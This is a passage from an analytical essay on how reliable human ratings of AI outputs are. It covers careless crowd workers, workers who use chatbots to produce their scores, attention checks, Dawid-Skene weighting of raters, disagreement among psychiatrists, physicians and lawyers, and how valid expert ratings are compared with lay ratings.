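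The teachers had the advantage of having already read 200 human stories when they started on GPT-2's, and they said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of expertise, practice and diligence. The teachers' preference for the human stories still seems solid, since two other groups of three teachers, one hired by Karpinska and colleagues and one by Chiang and Lee, also found those stories more coherent, relevant and likable.

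Teachers also produce outliers. Two teachers rescored the 60 stories they had disagreed on most, without seeing their earlier scores, and then discussed them. In about a fifth of the cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier score because of a lapse. Other disagreements arose because one teacher lacked some background knowledge, or because slang suited a story but broke grammar rules. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness.

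### Ratings of stories without reading the context

*STORIUM* (Akoury, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same submission pattern a year earlier. Storium is a website where people write long stories together. Akoury and colleagues let the site's writers ask a version of GPT-2 for the next few sentences and rate the results. They also asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate 100 such passages, with three workers per passage. The workers saw the same background about the plot and characters that the model had received.

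The reported working time averaged ten minutes, which is plenty, but the median time between submissions showed that most workers hadn't read the background. Akoury and colleagues then reran the task, showing workers only the generated passage and dropping the question about relevance. The table shows the average scores for the better-rated of two versions of the model, with Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters, in brackets.

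| | Fluency | Coherence | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storium authors | 3.96 | 3.41 | 3.32 | 2.55 |
| Workers, with background | 3.59 (0.17) | 3.50 (0.10) | 3.27 (0.07) | 3.32 (0.09) |
| Workers, without background | 4.01 (0.46) | 3.63 (0.27) | 3.28 (0.12) | not asked |

The authors' average scores for the four criteria differ by up to 1.41 points, while those of the first group of workers differ by at most 0.32. These workers scored the model lower than the authors did on fluency, its best quality, and higher on relevance, its worst. We would expect this pattern if many of the workers' scores were uninformative, although the authors and workers may have rated different passages.

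Without the long background, raters agreed much more on fluency, and their average score came within 0.05 points of the authors'. Shortening the task apparently improved the ratings more than the entry requirements, which already included a 99% approval rate. However, raters cannot judge relevance without the background, and the authors gave relevance their lowest scores.

### AI tools and bots

A worker can now ask a chatbot for the scores. The best evidence on how often this happens is from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of the 712,930 tasks these workers had submitted on Prolific since December 2022. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, but it had contributed to only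 1.0% of all submissions. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

About half of the assisted submissions, or 0.5% of the total, involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Even if all of these were uninformative, gaps between averages would shrink by roughly half a percent. The true share may be higher, because three-quarters of the people who donated their histories also used other AI services, which Sehgal and colleagues didn't observe. It may also be lower, because people who rarely use ChatGPT probably rely on it less. The average over all kinds of tasks is also a poor guide to one long, tedious rating task, where the temptation to use AI may be greater.

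Fully automated respondents seem to be common on only one of ten online platforms tested, Mechanical Turk. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) recruited 5,200 respondents across the ten, and its detector flagged 11% to 16% of those on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on each of the others. Differences in the quality of human respondents between types of platform had an effect several times larger than AI did. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific built the detector, funded the study and employs two of its authors. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

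The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of simple scripted bots. Some apparent bots are people, such as the respondents the researcher Litman describes in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, who live in other countries, speak little or no English, and fill out surveys for money. Their ratings would look much like random clicking.

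When Gordon and colleagues had three chatbots take their survey, the chatbots did better than humans on nearly all measures of quality, Retraction Watch reports. A worker who copies a capable chatbot's scores may therefore never be an outlier. If several workers on a panel do so, their scores will be close together and agreement will rise, but the researcher will have measured the chatbot's ratings instead of the workers'. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) warns of this kind of distortion, in which data look human but contain a model's systematic tendencies.

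Researchers who collect written answers can check the prose for signs of AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected such text from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Their most common clues were the writing style and unusually fast completion. Numeric scores contain no prose to check, and Prolific's own tool for detecting AI help checks only open-ended answers. Asking workers to explain some of their scores in a sentence would provide text to check, but it would also give them another reason to use a chatbot.

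### Attention checks and planted items

The usual defence is to include questions with a known answer. In SOMOS, one clip on each page told the listener which score to select, and workers got it wrong on 7.8% of the pages. Koppel and colleagues added three test comparisons to their real ones. In two, one program was clearly not a rewritten version of the original, and in the third the two programs were identical. They rejected anyone who did not prefer the right program, did not rate the identical ones equally, or ever submitted two answers within 11 seconds. Most workers had either all their submissions accepted or all rejected, which suggests that the checks measured something stable about the person. Many who failed the test comparisons had worked more slowly than the fastest good workers, so a time limit alone would have missed them.

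The number of mistakes a screening rule allows strongly affects how many conscientious workers it removes. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers click at random, the other 80 are conscientious but get 5% of simple questions wrong, and everyone answers three checks with five options each. A rule that allows no mistakes removes nearly all the random clickers but also about 11 conscientious workers. A rule that allows one mistake still removes about 18 of the random clickers and probably no more than one conscientious worker.

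A planted item has to be obvious, so it tests attention rather than knowledge. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, workers recognized answers to the wrong question almost every time but missed many factual errors. Autonomous AI agents are even harder to screen out, since according to Lin they pass nearly all conventional quality checks.

Approval rates are weaker still, because researchers rarely reject anyone. Karpinska and colleagues tried requiring a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, but still had to discard 35% of the ratings because they were done too quickly. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, researchers had approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions were known to forbid AI. An "expert" job title doesn't guarantee quality either. Internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and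 described by Futurism report gibberish and GPT-written text from contributors to a Scale AI programme between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's models.

### Medians and trimmed means

Instead of removing workers, a researcher can use an average that extreme scores hardly affect. The median of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 is 4, and would still be 4 if the 1 were a 3. A trimmed mean leaves out equal numbers of the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Without the 1 and the 5, these scores average 4.

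Using the median can undo the bunching. If half the scores are random and the careful half are all 5s, about 60% of the scores are 5s, because a fifth of the random ones are too. The median of a large panel is then 5, while the mean is 4. For an answer worth 1, the median is 1, so the medians show the full four-point gap between the two answers. With only five workers, though, the better answer's median is 5 only 68% of the time.

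The same property that makes the median useful when a minority of raters is careless makes it a poor choice when the minority has noticed something the others missed. If two of five raters find a serious error and the scores are 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, the mean is 3.8, the trimmed mean is 4 and the median is 5. As long as fewer than half the raters see a flaw, the median of a large panel is the same as it would be for a flawless answer.

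### Estimating each rater's reliability

Another approach is to give reliable raters more weight. The simplest way to judge reliability is to count how often a worker agrees with the majority. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight workers label each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither. It found several prolific workers labelling at random or by a fixed rule, removed those who matched the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time, and had others label the posts again. Agreement rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in one of the two affected batches and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the other.

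That rule can miss workers who don't read the posts. Most of the posts were neither for nor against Brexit, so someone who always chose "neither" would have matched the majority on most of them. A better method is to measure how useful each label from a worker is.

Dawid and Skene published the best-known model of this kind in 1979. It alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each rater's error rates.

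| Who marks the answer as flawed | Answers | Majority verdict | Probability of a flaw after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | Flawed | 0.99 |
| Ada and Ben | 6 | Flawed | 0.95 |
| Ada and Cleo | 6 | Flawed | 0.95 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1 | Flawed | 0.22 |
| Only Ada | 1 | Sound | 0.78 |
| Only Ben | 6 | Sound | 0.05 |
| Only Cleo | 6 | Sound | 0.05 |
| Nobody | 7 | Sound | 0.01 |

The algorithm starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct, which makes 20 answers flawed and 20 sound. It then calculates each rater's error rates. Ada marked 19 of the 20 flawed answers and 1 of the 20 sound ones, so her rates are 0.95 and 0.05. Ben and Cleo each marked 14 flawed answers and 6 sound ones, so their rates are 0.70 and 0.30.

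Next, the algorithm uses these rates to reconsider every answer. Take the one that only Ada marked. Half of all answers are flawed, so the odds of a flaw start at 1. Ada's mark is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely for a flawed answer as for a sound one. Ben's silence is 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 times as likely, and so is Cleo's. The odds are therefore

1 × 19 × 0.43 × 0.43 ≈ 3.5

which is a probability of 3.5 / 4.5, or 0.78. The answer now counts as probably flawed, although two of the three raters passed it. The one that only Ben and Cleo marked now counts as probably sound.

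In the next round, the algorithm recalculates the error rates with these probabilities in place of the majority verdicts. Ada's detection rate rises to 0.96, and Ben's and Cleo's fall to 0.66. The algorithm continues until the numbers stop changing.

For scores from 1 to 5, the model gives each rater a table showing how likely they are to give each score to an answer of each true quality level. This handles some causes of outliers. If a worker reversed the scale, their table shows that they give 1s to the best answers, so the model can still learn from their scores. A worker who clicks at random, or always clicks 4, is equally likely to give a particular score whatever the answer's quality, so their scores leave the model's odds for each quality level unchanged.

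But a five-point table has 20 separate probabilities to estimate, and most of the workers in the story experiments rated only one or two stories. The model also assumes that each rater is equally reliable on every subject and that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Cleo always agree, because both judge an answer by its tone or both ask the same chatbot, so they form the majority every time. The algorithm rates both as perfect in the first round, counts every disagreement from Ada as an error, and never changes its estimate.

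### When the outlier is right

The main objection to this filtering is that it can remove the score of the one rater who saw the error. This risk is greater when the error is harder to see. If only 10% of raters notice a flaw, as with the worst of the code assertions that programmers judged, then in 80% of the five-person panels where anyone notices it, only one person does. A rule that drops isolated low scores would remove most of the evidence of these flaws and leave scores that agree closely.

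Filters can also treat the expected answer as the correct one. In SOMOS, the rule that flagged the most pages (36.4%) applied unless the real recording scored more than about 0.1 points above the synthetic clips' average. This rule flags careless listeners, but also attentive ones who can't hear the difference. As speech systems improve, it will flag more attentive listeners, and real speech will still score higher in the filtered data.

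The best reply is that a researcher should remove raters rather than individual scores, using evidence other than the disputed score. If the fifth worker in the opening example failed two attention checks and spent 13 seconds per answer, the researcher can remove all of that worker's scores, including those that agree with everyone else's. If the worker passed the checks, the score of 1 should stay. This approach loses little real disagreement if carelessness is concentrated in a few people, as it seems to have been among the workers who labelled Reddit posts and those who compared programs. The researcher should also set the removal rule before looking at the results.

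This reply is weaker when each worker rates only an answer or two, because there is little other evidence. Researchers can then ask a rater who gave a 1 to reread the answer and name the sentence that is wrong, so that another person can check it. If the claim is false, the four high scores were the mistake. If the rater can't find an error and withdraws the score, the 1 was a lapse, like those the two teachers discovered when they scored their stories again.

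Checking settles less when raters are judging whether a story is enjoyable. The three teachers all read every story, but their alpha for likability was slightly below zero for both kinds of story. Removing the unusual likability scores would mean deciding whose taste counts, and reporting all the scores would be more honest than reporting any average.

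## Why experts sometimes disagree as much as lay raters

The English teachers who couldn't agree on likability were practised, careful readers, and other experts have agreed no better. SummEval's developers had a lower alpha than the crowd workers in their first round, and the clinically trained raters of emotional-support replies reached a kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement. Expertise reduces guessing and missed errors, but it also gives raters more to disagree about. Experts may weigh the same qualities differently, follow rival schools of practice or hold answers to more exact standards than a generalist would. Some also work in fields where people have never agreed on what a good answer is.

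### Five experts ranking research reports

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had five experts rank long AI-written reports that answered computer science questions. Four of the experts had a doctorate and one had a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, two experts separately read reports by three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking contains three pairs of reports, so the researchers could compare the experts' verdicts on 600 pairs.

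The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. Raters who chose evenly and at random among "first is better", "second is better" and "tie" would agree on 33%.

The researchers add that agreement rises to 82.9% if a pair gets half credit when one expert saw a tie and the other picked a winner. But half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, even if all the remaining 45% of pairs were of this kind. Full credit could produce 82.9%, with a tie against a winner in 27.9% of pairs and opposite winners in the other 17.1%. If the researchers gave full credit, the experts disagreed more often about whether a difference was large enough to matter than about which answer was better.

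Experts also agreed more when the systems they compared were ranked further apart. Agreement was 73.1% when they compared the first and last of the six systems, and 55.3% when they compared the top two. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing systems of similar quality, which would divide any group of raters.

### Same observations, different weights

Experts can agree about every detail of a report and still disagree about the report. Suppose two experts score reports for citations and for coverage, and each combines the two into an overall score:

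overall = w × citations + (1 − w) × coverage

The first expert cares mostly about citations (w = 0.75) and the second mostly about coverage (w = 0.25). Both give report X a 5 for citations and a 2 for coverage, and both give report Y the reverse. The first expert's overall scores are 4.25 for X and 2.75 for Y, and the second's are 2.75 and 4.25. They prefer opposite reports without disagreeing about a single fact. In general, their overall scores differ by

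(w₁ − w₂) × (citations − coverage)

so the weights make no difference for a report that is equally good at both.

How much this matters across a set of reports depends on how strongly the qualities correlate. If citations and coverage vary equally and are uncorrelated, the two experts' overall scores correlate at 0.60. If the two qualities instead correlate at 0.8, the overall scores correlate at 0.95. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* derives a more general model, in which the correlation between cues (here, the qualities) is central to how much judges agree. Agreement also depends on the number of cues, how the judges weigh and distinguish them, and how reliable the judges are.

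A halo effect, like correlated cues, makes differences in how raters weight qualities matter less. A lay rater who gives a report nearly the same score on every quality will reach nearly the same overall score whatever the weights. A lay panel may agree more closely than an expert panel because its members distinguish fewer qualities.

The five experts seem to have weighted the criteria differently. For part of the study, they ranked the reports and also scored each one on separate criteria. One expert's rankings most closely matched their own scores for relevance and coverage. Another's most closely matched their scores for relevance and for whether the cited sources supported the claims. These patterns are rough because each is based on at most ten questions, and some of the differences between experts may be due to chance.

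### Near experts, deep experts and the LLM judge

The separate scores came from two settings. In the near-expert setting, each of the four computer scientists picked five existing questions close to their own field. In the deep-expert setting, each of the five experts wrote five new questions on subjects they knew intimately and rated the answers. The researchers compared the ratings with those of an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the judge and the expert agreed about a pair of reports, and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

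| | Near experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking | 65.0%, 0.50 | 57.3%, 0.25 |
| Coverage of the necessary points | 58.3%, 0.49 | 60.0%, 0.21 |
| Relevance | 43.3%, 0.26 | 54.7%, 0.23 |
| Citations that support their claim | 50.0%, 0.32 | 50.7%, 0.27 |
| Claims that have full support | 63.3%, 0.59 | 53.3%, 0.43 |

The judge correlates less with the deep experts in every row. The researchers conclude that a language model has enough knowledge to assess a report as a general researcher would, but can't reproduce a specialist's expectations. They suggest, for example, that specialists have more specific ideas of how much support a claim needs. A generalist might accept a survey article as a source where a specialist expects the original experiment.

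When reviewing 151 disagreements with the judge about relevance, deep experts deferred to the judge less often than near experts did and more often called the difference subjective. Each group insisted on its own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time.

The sample is too small to support much of this. On overall rankings, the judge agreed with near experts on 39 of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 43 of 75. Even if these pairs were independent, which they aren't, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +24 percentage points. The questions, one of the six systems and one of the experts also differed between the settings.

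Only one expert rated each question in these two settings, so nobody knows whether deep experts agree with one another less than near experts do. Even a judge that perfectly captured what experts have in common would correlate with a single expert at only √R, where R is the reliability of that expert's scores. That correlation would be 0.8 for a reliability of 0.64 and 0.5 for a reliability of 0.25. The judge's lower correlations in the deep setting could therefore mean that it missed what specialists know, or that each specialist's expectations were more personal. Having a second specialist rate the same reports would help tell these explanations apart.

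The same reasoning explains how an LLM judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product, the average kappa was 0.48 between two experts, but 0.59 between an expert and one LLM judge and 0.55 between an expert and another. The evaluation rightly describes this as alignment with a noisy panel, not as evidence that the judges are superior.

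### Psychiatrists with different priorities

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

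| Criterion | ICC for one psychiatrist | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

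Laypeople rating emotional-support replies had ICCs between 0.08 and 0.29, so these psychiatrists agreed about as poorly, although the two groups had different tasks.

The boundaries criterion concerns how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained in an interview that to score high, a reply had to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2.

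A steady gap in severity between raters is enough to push alpha below zero, as it did for the crowd workers in the invented example at the start. The psychiatrists also differed in severity, with average scores of 3.82 for the most lenient and 2.13 for the strictest. Jafari and colleagues read the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. That is true of the averages, but if the psychiatrists had ranked the replies in opposite orders, the ICC would be negative too.

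In the interviews, the three experts described different priorities. The most lenient asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. The second asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. The strictest asked whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts disagree because their clinical philosophies are incompatible, and that more training or discussion would only produce a false consensus.

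This explains convincingly why the psychiatrists differed, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing could have reduced their disagreement. The dispute about boundaries combines a factual question, whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, with a value judgment about whether it should. If the form had asked the factual question on its own, all three psychiatrists would probably have given the same answer nearly every time. A separate question could have recorded their disagreement about the value judgment. Because the study had only one psychiatrist per philosophy, it also can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's scoring habits.

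The strictest psychiatrist's outlook is less clear than Jafari and colleagues suggest, because they state that 5 is the best score on every criterion but later treat high harm scores as meaning more harm. This rater gave the highest averages on both harm criteria, 4.73 and 4.78. If 5 was the best score, this rater considered the replies safer than anyone else on the panel did and was strict only about other qualities.

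The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts than about replies that risked punishing behaviour related to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their scores lay on average 0.60 points from their mean for the first group and 0.46 points for the second. Jafari and colleagues emphasize that the experts agreed least where the stakes were highest. The direction of the difference is fairly well supported, but its size is only 0.14 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

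### Physicians and missing information

Physicians differ much less in how strictly they judge when the questions are narrower. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer to a health question met one specific criterion. For most answers, two physicians judged each criterion. Which physician gave the verdict explained only 2.4% of the variation.

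The physicians still split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so their kappa is only about 0.37. The table shows how often they split on different kinds of cases. The last three rows come from a subset of 8,526 cases for which other physicians had classified the uncertainty in the user's question.

| Kind of case | Share on which physicians split |
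|---|---|
| Asking the user for missing context | 30.0% |
| Referring emergencies | 25.8% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 19.2% |
| Question with missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |
| Question with genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Question with no uncertainty | 13.2% |

Medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how often physicians disagreed, which counts against the idea that experts disagree mainly because the science is unsettled. Physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer should admit the evidence is mixed. Missing information doubled the rate of disagreement, presumably because each physician imagined a different patient. One of the psychiatrists gave the same explanation for disagreement within their panel.

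Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to judgments specific to a case, after accounting for the physician and the criterion. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the answer, so the 81.8% includes real differences in quality. Based on how often physicians split, disagreement makes up roughly 60% of all the variation. The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Physicians also did not disagree less within their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had rated, and they acknowledge that the test could have missed a real effect.

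Other medical studies report similar levels of agreement, which also vary with the material. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians grading 911 items for a Japanese version of HealthBench had a kappa of 0.512. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed 77% of the time on responses to NEJM Healer cases and 88% on responses to emergency-room cases. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared a group of mostly residents with more senior physicians, the hardest answers to grade were often plausible ones that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. Physicians disagree on such answers because some fill in the missing step themselves and others want to see it written down.

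If the material causes the disagreement, experts and lay raters should disagree about the same items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students in political science and 165 crowd workers classified texts from 14 published studies, and the crowd workers disagreed more about the texts the students had disagreed about. Clearer instructions increased agreement among the students, who had deliberately not discussed any cases.

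### Lawyers, from exam answers to legal meaning

Lawyers agree most on tasks that resemble marking an exam. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers used a 1-to-10 scale to score AI answers to bar exam questions on their use of the facts, the articles cited and the legal analysis. The lawyers' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.74.

Three legal experts in *LEXam* (2025) scored 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by 1.95 points on average, and had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of 0.49. An expert who consistently scores lower than the others reduces kappa but not the correlation. The experts therefore ranked the answers fairly similarly but probably disagreed about how many points each deserved.

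Agreement is lower when lawyers have to interpret a broad standard. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts who judged whether technical documents complied with the European Union's AI Act had an alpha of 0.651, despite a training session on the law. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), alpha was only 0.10 among five annotators who judged whether a simplified text kept its legal meaning. Two of the five regularly disagreed with the other three, which is consistent with different readings of the law, though the paper doesn't establish that this was the reason.

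Breaking an answer into smaller points helps experts agree on some criteria. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) had lawyers score each piece of information in an answer separately instead of giving the whole answer a score out of 5. Agreement about correctness improved by 11%, but agreement about relevance stayed low. Unlike its truth, a statement's relevance often depends on the client.

Some low agreement coefficients for lawyers don't reflect real disagreement. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time about whether a step of legal reasoning was present, yet kappa was 0.14 because nearly every step was present. Similarly, in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two legal annotators gave most items the same high rating. Their exact agreement ranged from 64.3% on how generally an AI system had stated a legal issue to 100% on the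 outcome of the case.

### Experts who disagree with themselves

Two experts with the same standard would still give different scores if neither applied it consistently. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Nine experts, three in language processing and six in the IT industry, had scored AI-written, patent-based business proposals on six criteria: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and whether the proposal met a real need.

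About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25.0% fell by one point. These changes correspond to a typical error of about 0.56 points in a single score (√(0.625 / 2)), so two experts with identical standards would often differ by a point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, but all three percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so there could have been as few as eight.

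They also don't report how well the nine experts agreed with one another. They measure the differences between experts only indirectly, by having a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each expert's scores. Before any adaptation, its predictions were exactly right between 2.3% and 33.8% of the time, depending on the expert. A model that often predicts one number will match an expert who often gives that number, so this range shows that the experts used the scale differently, but not how often they disagreed about the same proposal.

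Lin and colleagues also conclude that subjective criteria are harder to predict. After they adapted the model to each expert, it was right 36.4% of the time on technical validity but only 4.1% on innovativeness. Random guessing would do better than 4.1% even on a ten-point scale, so the model probably had a systematic bias on innovativeness. Market size also fits the conclusion badly, because they introduce it as a subjective criterion but the model predicted it almost as well as technical validity.

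One result suggests that experts can't fully explain their own standards. Adding an expert's written criteria to the model's adaptation made its predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. However, the experts wrote these criteria after scoring, and a model this small may make poor use of them.

### Must experts agree to be experts?

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement with other experts in the same field is a necessary condition of expertise. If two doctors read the same scan and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them is wrong. By this standard, the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries would not count as expert judgments.

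James Shanteau, another psychologist, emphasised the task more. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) observes that researchers who study decisions had mostly looked at fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who study thinking had concentrated on static fields such as physics. He attributes the two groups' different conclusions about how good experts are to the fields they chose. Rating a chatbot's reply to a distressed person belongs with the behavioural fields, since the reply's quality depends on what that person does next. In a chapter on expert disagreement, Shanteau adds that decision researchers often seem perplexed by it, although people have long regarded it as necessary.

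Agreement is even harder to reach on matters of taste. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) cites studies in which wine experts' scores in blind tastings had average correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5. Renowned critics agreed more closely, but they weren't tasting blind.

If experts in such fields needn't agree, researchers need another way to tell them from people who are guessing. Weiss and Shanteau proposed one in 2003, which *Criteria for performance evaluation* gives as a ratio:

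index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how differently a judge responds to different cases, and inconsistency is how differently the same judge responds to the same case on separate occasions. Judging expertise requires both measures, because a judge who gives everything a 3 is consistent, and one who clicks at random gives different cases different scores.

In the invented example below, four judges score three answers twice, some weeks apart. Discrimination is the variance of a judge's three averages, and inconsistency is the average variance between the two scores for the same answer. (Variance is the square of the SD.)

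| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5, 5 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 4.08 | 0.17 | 24.5 |
| Expert 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 1, 2 | 3.58 | 0.17 | 21.5 |
| Novice 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Novice 2 | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The two experts' average scores for the same answer differ by a mean of 2 points, with a correlation of almost exactly 0. The novices gave identical scores the first time, and their averages differ by only 0.17 points. Yet both experts have an index more than 40 times as high as either novice's, because each expert finds large differences between the answers and finds the same differences again weeks later. The novices agree mainly because they barely distinguish the answers, and their small preferences are no larger than their own inconsistency.

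Some experts who disagree would still score poorly on the index. The psychiatrist who gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries hardly discriminated between them, even if the reason was principled. Nobody can calculate the index for most of the panels in this section, because hardly any of the experts rated the same answer twice. Lin and colleagues did collect repeated scores, which imply an inconsistency of about 0.31, but they don't report how much each expert's scores differed between proposals.

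A high score on the index also doesn't prove expertise. A judge who gave every long answer a 5 and every short one a 1 would be perfectly consistent and discriminate sharply, whether or not the long answers were any good. The index may also miss real expertise. In the first of two studies in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk of flying in various weather conditions. Scores on the index didn't differ significantly between the three groups and weren't related to flight experience.

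## When expert ratings are the more valid measure

A whole panel can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, like the judge who rewards only length. Suppose researchers want to know how correct a set of answers is. One panel responds only to correctness, apart from some noise. The other responds to correctness just as strongly but also rewards polished prose, which is unrelated to correctness in this invented example. The first three rows of the table show how much each influence adds to the variance of a rater's scores, in arbitrary units.

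| | Panel that rates correctness only | Panel that also rewards polish |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from correctness | 1 | 1 |
| Variance from polish | 0 | 3 |
| Variance from noise | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of one rater with correctness | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of a ten-rater average with correctness | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The second panel's raters agree much more, but their ratings are much less valid. Adding raters helps the first panel because their noise cancels out, but it does almost nothing for the second because those raters all like polish, and averaging preserves whatever they share. Low agreement does limit validity, since the √R ceiling on correlations applies here too. But the second panel's ceiling is 0.89, and a single rater's validity is only half that.

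The effect of polish on the ratings counts as error here only because the researchers wanted to measure correctness. If they had wanted to measure how much readers would like the answers, the second panel might have been better.

### What the rating is for

The best test of correctness is a check that doesn't depend on opinion, such as running code. Where no such check exists, a domain expert is usually the next best. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. One dietitian objected that an answer misleadingly blamed carbohydrates alone for raising a health risk. A reader without nutrition training could easily have accepted that claim, so a high rating from that reader would be weak evidence that it was true.

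Judging an answer's safety takes both experts and users. A psychologist in the same study called one answer harmful because it told the user what disorder they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. Users might like such an answer for being definite, much as lay readers of emotional-support replies often failed to notice endorsement. But an expert can only predict whether people will understand a warning and act on it, while a researcher can show users the answer and ask what they would do next.

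Professional quality means meeting the standards of a profession, so its members are the natural judges. A company that orders a translation into a language none of its staff can read needs another translator to check it. One professional may not be enough, given how much experts can disagree, but adding laypeople wouldn't solve that problem.

Users' own ratings are the best measure of their satisfaction. If a publisher wants to know whether people will enjoy a story, readers' ratings measure their enjoyment directly, while a novelist can only predict it. But satisfaction can mislead researchers who use it as a substitute for another quality, such as safety, because someone can be delighted with a diet plan that is bad for their kidneys.

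On many rating forms, raters mark only which answer is better overall. They have to decide for themselves how much correctness, safety and ease of reading should count, and experts and laypeople tend to decide differently.

### Professional translators and the claim of human parity

The choice of raters affected a well-known claim in machine translation. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. By one of their definitions, a system reaches parity when its quality scores don't differ significantly from those of human translations. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers.

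In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), five people ranked three translations of each sentence: one by a person, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google Translate. Two were professional translators. The other three were native Chinese speakers who researched language processing and had advanced English but no translation qualifications. All five saw the sentences in their original order and could read the ones before and after each sentence they ranked.

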